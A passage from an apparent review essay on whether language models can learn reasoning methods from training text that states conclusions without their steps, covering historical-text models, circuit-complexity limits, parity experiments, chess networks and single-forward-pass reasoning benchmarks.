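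An influence study would also have trouble detecting a method that a model had inferred from faint traces in millions of documents, because each document's score would be tiny. Ruis and colleagues did find that the models relied less on individual documents for reasoning than for facts, especially the larger model. This is consistent with such inference, but also with thousands of documents showing the same procedure.

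### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before a discovery cannot have read about it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has therefore proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and testing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein put forward in 1915. According to Zhang Jiaxin, several groups have built models of this kind, and the results remain far from a breakthrough like Einstein's.

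Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. Hla described the photoelectric effect to it, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it did not develop the idea further. Most of its attempts failed and mainly imitated the language of old physics.

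The remark about pulses is hard to interpret. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that a discovery is by definition absent from the training data, and argues that no boundary fully separates discoveries from hallucinations. Someone who already knows quantum theory can pick the one promising sentence out of many bad ones more easily than a physicist in 1900 could have.

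In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by generalising from data, and could not have deduced its axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, which is inventing a hypothesis that would explain the facts. Zahavy concedes that a language model might manage the deductions if it were given Einstein's assumptions. Hla's model started with the lift thought experiment and still made no progress, so it probably lacked more than the capacity for abduction.

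Zahavy's stronger claim, that language models are structurally incapable of abduction, now looks doubtful. In May 2026 AI disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. Zhang Jiaxin reports that Mullainathan saw real conceptual progress in how the AI introduced small new abstractions. But current systems train on much more than human text.

Levine and colleagues, whose model talkie has a training cut-off at the end of 1930, suggest testing it on later inventions such as the helicopter and the Turing machine, but they report no result. They did test it on programming, which hardly any text of the time could have taught it. They gave it a few Python programs as examples and 100 attempts at each new problem. All its correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example. For its best result, it was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter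 five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, though changing one character is a small step beyond the example.

The same base model does somewhat more when it is trained on demonstrations of the work itself. *talkie-1930-coder*, a version fine-tuned on 100,000 records of software repair, fixes 4.48 percent of the problems in a standard set of real programming faults. Because those records are modern, this is evidence of what a model trained on historical text can then learn from demonstrations, not of what it infers from old books.

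Failure on these tests is weak evidence against the argument from prediction, because models that have retained little of the recorded past are poorly equipped to discover relativity. Luo and colleagues asked historical models about events from before the models' own cut-offs. Their 1913 model, after fine-tuning, gave a correct account with the right year for at most 6.2 percent of the events, and talkie did so for 34.5 percent.

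Scanning errors are part of the cause. Levine and colleagues found that training on old texts transcribed by conventional software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on the same texts transcribed by people. They also trained a twin of talkie on modern web pages, using the same amount of computation, to separate the effect of the period from that of the method. The twin did better overall, but excluding questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were about equal on basic language and number skills.

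Even the wording of a test affects a model's score. Luo and colleagues had a modern model rewrite a set of questions about everyday situations into the prose of the 1800s. The 1913 model's score rose from 36.2 to 40.0 percent, while the score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2 to 54.0 percent.

If a model succeeded, the answer might have leaked into its training text. Talkie contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, despite its cut-off. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library catalogue dated each serial by the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter. Leaks were rare in their tests, but a single page on relativity could spoil an Einstein test.

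*The Einstein Test* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure. Developers would first submit their system's design and training method. An expert committee would then choose a historical breakthrough, and the system would receive everything known up to that point and nothing later. Because the developers would not know in advance which breakthrough would be chosen, they could not build hints about it into the system.

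A clean success would show that a model can reach a conclusion that nobody had written down. As with AlphaZero's discoveries in Go, it would not show that the model had recovered anyone's working habits. A better test for recovery would be to give a date-limited model ordinary problems and watch whether, for example, it tries small cases first or abandons an approach that is going badly. The old text would need careful selection for this test too, because Luo and colleagues' corpus includes court proceedings, parliamentary debates and written dialogues, in which people sometimes correct themselves or change their minds.

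## Why a conclusion without its steps is hard to learn

A conclusion stated without its steps is hard for a language model to learn for two reasons. Working it out may take more computation than one forward pass allows. Even when one forward pass is enough, training may need far too many examples to find the right computation.

### What one forward pass can compute

Suppose someone rearranges five cups, calling out each move, and then asks where each cup ended up. A listener would update the arrangement after each move, so a hundred moves would take a hundred updates in sequence. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers. A longer list of moves gives each layer more tokens to process in parallel but adds no layers, so the number of operations the transformer can do in sequence stays the same.

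Complexity theorists study this kind of computation under the name TC⁰. This is the class of problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth whose gates compute AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote over any number of inputs, with the number of gates growing no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier result that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that the precision of the network's numbers grows with the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to represent positions in the text. If TC⁰ is strictly smaller than certain classes that contain it, as complexity theorists generally conjecture, no such transformer can track the cups through arbitrarily long lists or always tell whether a route exists between two points in a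 network of one-way streets.

Merrill and Sabharwal then worked out how much a transformer gains by writing tokens before it answers. Their main result includes the relation

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

where n is the length of the input and CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. The set on the left contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The set on the right contains those it can solve with about t(n) + log n cells of memory.

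A transformer therefore needs to write only one token per machine step. If the number of tokens grows only as log n, the gain is small, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it would help. If it grows in proportion to n, a transformer can track the cups by writing down the arrangement after each move. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves in polynomial time. The proof that transformers can simulate the machine assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens. The upper limit on what transformers can solve holds without these assumptions.

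These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with ideal parameters. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested trained networks on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements. Small transformers that had learned to write the arrangement after each move solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 moves. When the researchers erased what the networks had written, accuracy fell to chance (1 in 60). Transformers trained without steps solved short lists but failed on long ones, and those with more layers solved longer lists before failing.

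He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. This lowered the models' accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. The drop is weaker evidence of a limit, because nobody knows how well a single forward pass could do on those problems, and the models had been trained to rely on their chains.

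If a text goes straight from a question to an answer that a model cannot compute in one forward pass, training on more such text will not teach the model to compute it. The model can memorise particular answers or guess. Many other conclusions can be computed in one forward pass, but a model can still fail to learn how to compute them.

### Parity on five bits

The standard example is parity, or whether a row of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Writing each one as −1 and each zero as +1 makes the parity equal to the product of the row, which is +1 when the number of ones is even and −1 when it is odd.

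A training example that shows only the answer looks like this:

−1, +1, −1, −1, −1 → **+1**

With the running products written out, the same example becomes:

−1, +1, −1, −1, −1 → −1, −1, +1, −1, **+1**

The first running product is a copy of the first bit. Each later product is the previous one times the next bit, so a learner only has to discover how to multiply two signs, which has four cases. One example contains four of these multiplications.

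Suppose the answer is the product of five bits, each +1 or −1. A learner that sees only the bits and the answer can discover almost nothing until it has the whole rule. Of the 16 rows that begin with −1, exactly eight have the product +1, so the first bit doesn't help to predict the answer, and neither does any other single bit. Even four of the five bits are useless, since changing the fifth always reverses the answer. Gradient descent, the ordinary method of training a network by small adjustments, makes no progress because no partial version of the rule reduces the loss. A network can memorise all 32 rows of five bits, but 50 bits have about a quadrillion rows, which is too many to memorise.

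A shallow transformer can compute parity in one forward pass by averaging the bits to find how many are −1, then converting that count into odd or even. If training fails on parity, it is because suitable parameters are hard to find.

### What written steps save

*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) proves that written steps can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable. In the task, the answer is the parity of an unknown half of the d input bits. The steps are the parities of pairs of those bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, can reach any desired accuracy by training on these steps if it is wide enough. The number of updates it needs is polynomial in d. When it trains on answers alone, its accuracy stays near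 chance unless the number of updates is exponential in d. This second result holds for gradient descent on the full data, but not for training on small random batches, which can learn parities from a specially designed starting point.

The network trains on correct earlier steps but must rely on its own afterwards, so errors can carry forward through a long chain. But Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the steps' error rates. If each of 100 steps goes wrong once in 10,000 cases, the answer is wrong at most 1 percent of the time.

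They also trained a transformer the size of BERT-base, a widely used language model from 2018. It learned the 32-bit task easily when the training data included the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates. Their broader theorem shows that a network can efficiently learn any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, given enough intermediate steps in the data. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions are impossible for any polynomial-time method to learn from answers alone.

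Even a very simple network can suffice if its training data includes enough intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) studies linear predictors, which choose each token using only weighted sums of the earlier ones. It shows that for any function a Turing machine computes efficiently, there is a dataset of worked computations from which a linear predictor can learn to approximate the function. The difficulty then lies in the dataset, which must contain the intermediate results in a form the predictor can use.

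Malach also found a tradeoff between the number of steps and the difficulty of learning each one. If each step combines k bits, computing the parity of n bits takes about n/k steps, but for the usual training methods the difficulty of learning a step grows exponentially with k. With 64 bits, a learner looking for the right pair has 2,016 candidates, while one looking for the right group of eight has 4.4 billion. So an author who combines several steps into one shortens the text but can make it much harder to learn from.

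Malach's experiment used the task that Newman had given GPT-4, multiplying two four-digit numbers. A network with 775 million parameters and no attention trained on three quarters of all possible pairs, with the long multiplication written out. On pairs it had not seen, it got 96.9 percent of the products exactly right, compared with a reported 5.3 percent for GPT-4.

### Whether answers contain enough information

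In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) calculated how many examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, which is called the sample complexity. In their model, a single unknown rule generates one token at a time, and the token after T steps is the answer. The learner has a class of candidate rules that includes the true one. They measure the richness of this class by its VC dimension, D, which is the size of the largest set of inputs for which each possible pattern of yes-or-no outputs is matched by some rule in the class.

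For yes-or-no tokens, the number of examples needed to learn from answers alone grows at most in proportion to D × T, and for some classes of rules it grows that fast. When the examples include all T tokens, the number grows at most in proportion to D × log T. With D = 10 and T = 1,000, there is a class of rules for which any learner given only answers, and fewer than 5,000 of them, can with at least 80 percent probability still be wrong on at least a quarter of new cases.

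Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, removed the remaining dependence on the length T when D is finite and the examples show every step, so the number of examples needed has a fixed limit. When the examples show only answers, the number needed can grow with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class of rules, so hiding the steps does not always require many more examples. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) apply a stricter test, in which one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong.

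A simpler theorem from Joshi and colleagues shows that answers can contain plenty of information. If there are N candidate rules, the number of examples needed, with or without steps, is at most

(2/ε) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

where ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance of failing to reach it. The parity of an unknown subset of 50 bits has 2⁵⁰ candidate rules. With ε and δ both at 1 percent, the formula gives about 7,900 examples. So a few thousand bare answers are enough to identify the rule, provided the learner can find a rule that fits them.

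A learner can find a parity rule quickly by treating the examples as simultaneous equations and solving them. Gradient descent does not do this, and for many other rules no quick method seems to exist. Joshi and colleagues study rules that compare a weighted sum of the last d bits with a threshold. They prove that linear programming, a standard method, finds a suitable rule in polynomial time when the data include the steps, but that no polynomial-time method can do so from answers alone, assuming certain shallow circuits are hard to learn. That assumption would follow from the security of RSA encryption, among other things.

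Hanneke and colleagues open their paper by contrasting a master's polished proofs with the false starts and abandoned approaches behind them. Their theorem does not fully reflect this contrast, because it defines the chain as whatever tokens the true rule generates and so applies equally to chains with no false starts. The theorem is good evidence for including steps, but it does not establish whether dead ends are worth including too.

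### A mixture of answers and worked examples

All of these theorems compare data in which every example includes its steps with data in which none does, but human text is a mixture of the two. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on a simple mixture of this kind. Each training sequence was a row of random bits followed by either all the running products (with probability p) or only the parity.

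The network's accuracy depended on how the researchers took answers from it. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable next token. With 25 bits and p below about 1/3, greedy answers were no better than chance after 50,000 training iterations (12.8 million sequences), but above that threshold they were correct. Sampling draws each token at random according to the network's probabilities. Sampled answers were right (1 + p)/2 of the time, or 62.5 percent at p = 0.25.

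The network had learned to write out the running products as often as they appeared in the data, in a fraction p of cases. It was always right when it wrote them out, and otherwise it guessed and was right half the time. At p = 0.25, this gives a sampled accuracy of 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625.

The threshold follows from the first two tokens. In the five-bit example above, a long sequence starts with the first bit, −1. A short sequence starts with the answer, which the network can only guess. So the network gives −1 a probability of 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625, and greedy decoding chooses it. Given that first token, the sequence is long with probability 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, so the network gives continuing with the next product a probability of 0.4 and stopping 0.6. Greedy decoding therefore copies the first bit and stops, which is wrong here. For general p, continuing has probability 2p/(1 + p) and stopping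 has probability (1 − p)/(1 + p). Continuing is more probable when 2p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/3.

With 50 bits and p = 0.25, greedy accuracy was still at chance after about ten million training sequences. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding the network for correct answers. Greedy accuracy rose to 100 percent after a tiny fraction as many sequences, and the typical response grew from one token to 50.

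STaR, the simplest of the three reinforcement methods they used, shows why. The network answers many questions, a program discards the wrong answers, and the network trains on the rest. If the share of long responses, p, is 0.25, then out of 200 responses about 50 would be long and correct, 75 short and correct by luck, and 75 short and wrong. Discarding the wrong ones leaves 125, of which 50 are long, so the share of long responses rises from 25 to 40 percent, past the threshold of one third. In general, one round changes the share from p to 2p/(1 + p), which doubles the odds of a long response. Passing one third takes four rounds starting from 5 percent and nine starting from 0.1 percent.

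The network had already learned to multiply signs from the long sequences during next-token prediction, so reinforcement learning only had to make it use that method every time. When reinforcement learning began before the network had learned the method, responses sometimes grew longer without becoming correct. At p = 0.05, reinforcement learning was unreliable after 20,000 iterations of next-token prediction and worked more often after 50,000.

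Tsilivis and colleagues proved two theorems about a simplified model, a series of linear predictors that can use products of the latest token and each input bit. The first covers next-token prediction when p is below 3/4. After a polynomial number of updates, the model produces a long correct sequence with probability close to p and a short correct one with probability close to (1 − p)/2. Greedy decoding fails if p is below 1/3 and is perfect if p is above 1/3.

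The second theorem covers such a model with p below 1/3, trained using STaR with a reward that checks every step. The number of rounds needed for perfect greedy decoding grows only as the logarithm of (1 − p)/p. Total training remains polynomial in the number of bits d as long as p shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/d, so long sequences can be rare but not exponentially rare.

Prediction alone can succeed when there are few enough bits. Some transformers given 11 or 12 bits eventually learned to state the parity in a single token, without writing any steps. At 12 bits and p = 0.25, one of three runs succeeded within 100,000 iterations. The extra data that prediction alone required seemed to grow exponentially as the number of bits increased from 6 to 12. The successful runs confirm that the networks had enough capacity for parity but needed an impractical amount of data.

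### Multiplication and school mathematics

Tsilivis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained networks of 124 million parameters to multiply numbers of four, five or seven digits. The long sequences contained the full long multiplication. When p was small, greedy accuracy stayed near zero, while sampled accuracy in some runs jumped to about p, because guesses at a long product are almost never right. The threshold was closer to one half than one third. Reinforcement learning then raised greedy accuracy from about zero to 100 percent in several cases. With seven digits and p = 0.1, none of the three networks learned the long method during the initial training, and reinforcement learning did not fix this.

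A more realistic test used Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained model with about 3 billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school word problems with worked solutions. The model was fine-tuned on half of the training problems, only 5 percent of which kept their worked solutions. Its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of a model trained on all the solutions. Reinforcement learning on the other half quickly closed the gap.

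One question in the published examples asks for a girl's age, and the correct answer is 13. At the first reinforcement step, only one of 32 responses gave that answer. It had "could not solve the problem" where its reasoning should have been, so the first reward on this question went to a guess. After 118 steps, most responses to another question were full and correct solutions.

Accuracy then kept rising past that of the model trained on all the solutions, and the responses stopped resembling the worked examples. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the model was drawing on its pretraining. Even with no worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, reinforcement learning succeeded from two of the starting points they tried, and the responses did not get longer. Results on the MATH competition problems were similar but harder to interpret, because the Llama models in that test had probably trained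 heavily on MATH before their release. The parity networks had no earlier training, so they give clearer evidence about where an ability came from.

### How far parity resembles human text

Tsilivis and colleagues assume that the training data contains correct and complete demonstrations, even if they are rare, and argue that this is a natural way to think about internet text. That is surely true for school algebra, but much less certain for a problem like the windmill, since threads like Tao's are rare. If the data contains no demonstrations, p is zero, and doubling the odds has no effect.

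Even when demonstrations exist, there may be too few of them. If they made up one sequence in 150,000, the rough share of pretraining tokens estimated earlier for MathOverflow, 12.8 million sequences would include only about 85 demonstrations, although by the doubling rule 17 rounds of reinforcement would be enough. In the parity experiments with p = 0.05, a network had seen about 256,000 long sequences by the 20,000th iteration, and that was not reliably enough. A large language model would probably need fewer because it can reuse what it has learned from other text, but the number can't be estimated from the parity result.

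Parity is also an unusually hard case for learning from answers, because on most problems a partly correct method helps predict the answer. Someone who can find only the last digit of a product still knows part of the answer, but knowing 49 of 50 bits doesn't help predict the parity of all 50. A model that would make no progress on parity could therefore still improve gradually on many real tasks.

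The mixture also lacks the cues found in real text. The network can't predict from a row of bits whether running products will follow, so it can only reproduce the overall proportion. On the web, a heading such as "worked solution" makes written steps much more likely. A user may be able to get a model to write steps just by asking, as Xiang and colleagues did with GPT-4o and Claude, without any reinforcement learning.

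Real demonstrations contain mistakes, but these seem to matter less than one might expect. Tsilivis and colleagues reversed the final answer in 10 or 20 percent of the training sequences, and reinforcement learning still worked about as well. In a harsher test, each step had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, and later steps built on the mistakes. After next-token prediction, the network seemed to have learned nothing about parity, but reinforcement learning still produced accurate networks with some combinations of method and sampling settings.

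Published reasoning usually includes some of the steps, so it falls between the long and short sequences. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this case by adding sequences that skipped every other running product. The five-bit example would then read:

−1, +1, −1, −1, −1 → −1, +1, **+1**

Each new product now combines the previous one with two more bits. This is harder to learn than combining it with one, but far easier than finding the parity of the whole row at once. When complete and partial steps each appeared in 10 percent of the data, networks working with 15 bits learned in stages. Sampled accuracy rose from 50 to 55 percent when they had learned the complete steps, and later to 60 percent when they had learned the partial ones. When partial steps made up 35 percent of the data and complete steps still only 10 percent, next-token prediction alone led to correct greedy answers.

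A proof that omits routine steps can therefore still teach a method, given more examples. The windmill solution has a much bigger gap, between reading the question and thinking of a line that halves the points. If the difficulty of learning a combined step rises as steeply in mathematics as in Malach's analysis of parity, gaps of that size would be very hard to learn from finished proofs alone.

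## How much a larger model can work out without written steps

A larger network can do more computation in one forward pass, so it can sometimes go straight from a question to a conclusion that a smaller network could reach only by writing out the steps. This means a larger network can sometimes learn from text that leaves out too many steps for a smaller one.

### What skipping the steps costs

In the version of the cup problem with 60 possible arrangements, a network that writes down the arrangement after each move needs only one rule for how the next move changes the current arrangement, and it uses the same parameters every time. A network that has to answer at once can instead combine neighbouring moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of moves, so eight moves take three rounds and 128 moves take seven.

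Each round needs the equivalent of a table with 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries, giving the effect of any rearrangement followed by any other. In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own parameters, so for 128 moves the model has to learn this table seven times, from examples that show only the final arrangement. This may be why transformers trained without written steps needed more layers to handle longer lists.

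A network can also skip steps by recognising a situation. A chess player who sees a familiar attack does not have to calculate it. Recognition needs few layers, but the network has to store many patterns, and the training data has to contain enough examples of each.

### Chess without search

Chess engines make it possible to measure how much a model can work out without written steps. An engine searches through moves, replies and further moves, then scores the position with a single number that contains no record of the search.

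Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers on a chess engine's verdicts. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning, which would have taken about 24 years without parallel computing. The network received a position and a move, and learned to predict which of 128 ranges the estimate fell into. To play, it rated each legal move in a separate forward pass and chose the highest-rated.

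Memorising the verdicts would not have been enough, because the largest network had 270 million parameters, one for every 57 verdicts, and almost every new game soon reaches positions that never occurred in an earlier game.

In a tournament between programs, the networks with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters earned ratings of 2025, 2259 and 2299 on Elo, the standard measure of chess strength. The first increase in size added 234 points and the second only 40. Stockfish, with the same 50 milliseconds per move, reached 2711. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 412 points lower than its opponent should score about 9 percent. The gap was smaller on a set of 10,000 puzzles, where the largest network solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish 99.8 percent. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether further scaling would close the gap.

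Against people on Lichess, the largest network earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there it earned only 2299, possibly because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The network also had help from Stockfish, which chose the move when several moves all looked certain to win. On its own, the network tended to switch between plans in such positions and sometimes failed to win.

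Comparing the 270-million-parameter transformer with AlphaZero gives only a rough idea of how far size can make up for a lack of search, because the two systems learned in different ways. One of AlphaZero's networks, used alone, solved 82.0 percent of the puzzles, and AlphaZero solved 95.6 percent when it searched with 400 simulations per move. The transformer, about ten times the size of AlphaZero's networks, did almost as well without search as AlphaZero did with it. In full games, though, AlphaZero with search was rated 171 points higher.

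Depth also mattered among small networks with equal numbers of parameters. Those with two or four layers solved about half the puzzles or fewer, while those with eight or more solved around 80 percent. Going from 16 layers to 32 brought no further gain.

A network trained only on the engine's best move in each position solved 65.7 percent of the puzzles, while one of the same size trained on a verdict for every legal move solved 83.3 percent. Ruoss and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the amount of data, since each position has one best move but about 29 verdicts. A published proof is more like the best move, because it contains the approach that worked but no grades for the approaches that didn't.

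### Look-ahead inside a chess network

These results do not show whether such a network looks ahead or only recognises patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined a different network, the one that proposes moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. It has 109 million parameters in 15 layers and plays strongly even without the engine's search.

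In one of the researchers' chess puzzles, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then mates with a rook on another square. A network that only reacted to the current position would have no special use for the square where the rook will land. To test whether the network uses such squares, the researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied the network's internal values for one square, at one layer, from the altered board into its processing of the original. At the tenth layer, copying the values for the square where the player's second move would land had an average effect large enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. The most important of the other squares, leaving aside the first move's square and the altered one, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50 to 37 percent.

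They also found a component that often carried information from the square of the later move back to the square of the first. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, made the network's choice much worse in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple readout of the network's internal values, which identified the player's next move with 92 percent accuracy.

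Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, so their results show that look-ahead happens but not how often. The effects were also weaker in puzzles without a sacrifice like the knight's. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same engine's network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play, though this varies greatly by position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) presents evidence that the network's learned preferences can override look-ahead in the choice of move.

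Leela's network learned from games the engine played against itself. Training pushed it towards the moves that the engine's search ranked highest, without showing it how the search had reached them. So a network can acquire part of a thinking process from the conclusions alone, which supports the argument from prediction better than anything found in the language models discussed so far. But chess is a favourable case, because the rules are few and never change, a computer can label as many positions as needed, and a few moves of look-ahead fit into 15 layers.

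### Language models that must answer at once

Researchers can test language models in much the same way by forbidding written steps. Woodruff and colleagues (2026) did this in a study called *Think Fast*, and a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The tests cover mathematics, science, puzzles, programming and other subjects, with estimates of how long people take on the questions. In most of them the model has to give its answer as a single token. The researchers then fit a curve that relates success to human time:

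p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Based on the trend up to April 2026, the team expected horizons to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Five months later, it estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

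That estimate depends heavily on an assumption. Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 tests, leaving too few failures to determine the curve, and the single-token tests alone gave a horizon of 2.5 hours with no useful upper limit. So the researchers added ten imaginary tests, with tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the horizon to 18.7 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data justified the assumption. The reply was that a curve fitted to near-perfect scores is uninformative too, and that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles. Other versions of the assumption gave horizons from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute, using only mathematics, estimated 30 minutes.

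Even if the 18.7-minute estimate is right, it is a poor guide to whether Astra will succeed at any one task, because the fitted curve is very shallow (b = 0.554). On this curve, Astra's success rate has already dropped to 80 percent for tasks of 1.5 minutes, but is still 22 percent for tasks of three hours.

The raw scores are stronger evidence of progress. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests, with an average gain of 19.5 percentage points, although the two models received different prompts. The last column of the table gives the scores that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports with written reasoning, which may come from slightly different sets of questions.

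| Test | GPT-5.5, no steps | Astra, no steps | Astra, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% | 96.0% |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% | 98.5% |
| Harder grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% | 95.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | – |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | – |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | – |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3% | 15% | – |

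Written steps add only 7 points on the science questions but 40 on the harder grid puzzles. One likely reason is that even a science question that takes a person a long time can depend mostly on knowledge, which a model can recall in one forward pass, while a number puzzle has to be worked out. Astra's horizon was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics but about 15 seconds for KenKen, so a single figure in human minutes combines tasks the model does well in one forward pass with tasks it does badly.

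Before Astra, the gap between silent and written reasoning seemed to be widening. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons for models allowed to reason in writing had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown almost sevenfold a year. Silent horizons had doubled only about once a year, according to Subramani, who tested Astra separately. The two kinds of horizon were measured on different tasks, so only their growth rates can be compared, and only roughly.

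Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. Greenblatt found in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* that repeating the problem in the prompt substantially raised scores. Adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after the question raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 points. The numbers add no information or layers, and the most likely explanation is that they give the network more places to calculate in parallel. The effect varies between tests. On one test of strategic reasoning, adding just ten numbers lowered the score by 14 points.

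### Combining facts learned separately

Some questions need very little work, but the steps must be done in order. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall the age, 86, before it can look up the element, radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

Early results were poor. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models fine-tuned on invented facts, so the answer couldn't already be in the training data. For example, one document might say that an invented woman is married to an invented man, and another that the man was born in a particular town. The models failed when asked directly where the woman's husband was born, but they succeeded when one of the two facts was real and they had learned it in pretraining.

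A possible explanation is where the network stores the facts. The network can use the second fact only after it has found the first, so the second has to be available in a later layer. Training on text that states the two facts separately does nothing to put it there. Pretraining text mentions a real fact many times and in many contexts, which could leave copies of it in several layers. If so, silent recall requires the network to store the same content more than once, as the cup problem does.

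A model can also answer a multi-step question about real facts correctly without working through the steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" without knowing the year, because her name and that country often appear together. They therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training data.

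Newer models generally do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions without written steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 percent, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These figures roughly fit a rule in which each hop after the first succeeds at a fixed rate. At 60 percent per extra hop, Gemini would answer 36 percent of three-hop questions, and at 31 percent, Opus 4 would answer about 10 percent. If the rule held, Gemini would answer only about one in five four-hop questions.

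In September 2026 Subramani wrote 24 new prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave each one at least 20 times to both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One set of questions starts from a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that person's surname and then name the element with that atomic number. When the question named the city, Belgrade, Astra was always right and Sol was right 30 percent of the time. Astra's accuracy fell to 70 percent when the question instead described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, to 62 percent when it also described the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and to 20 percent when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Sol got almost none of these longer versions right.

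Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra when some of the facts are obscure, and two or three for Sol. The test was small and informal, but the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers. Someone who knew the facts could answer any question in under two minutes, well within the horizon estimated for Astra.

### The limit on silent steps

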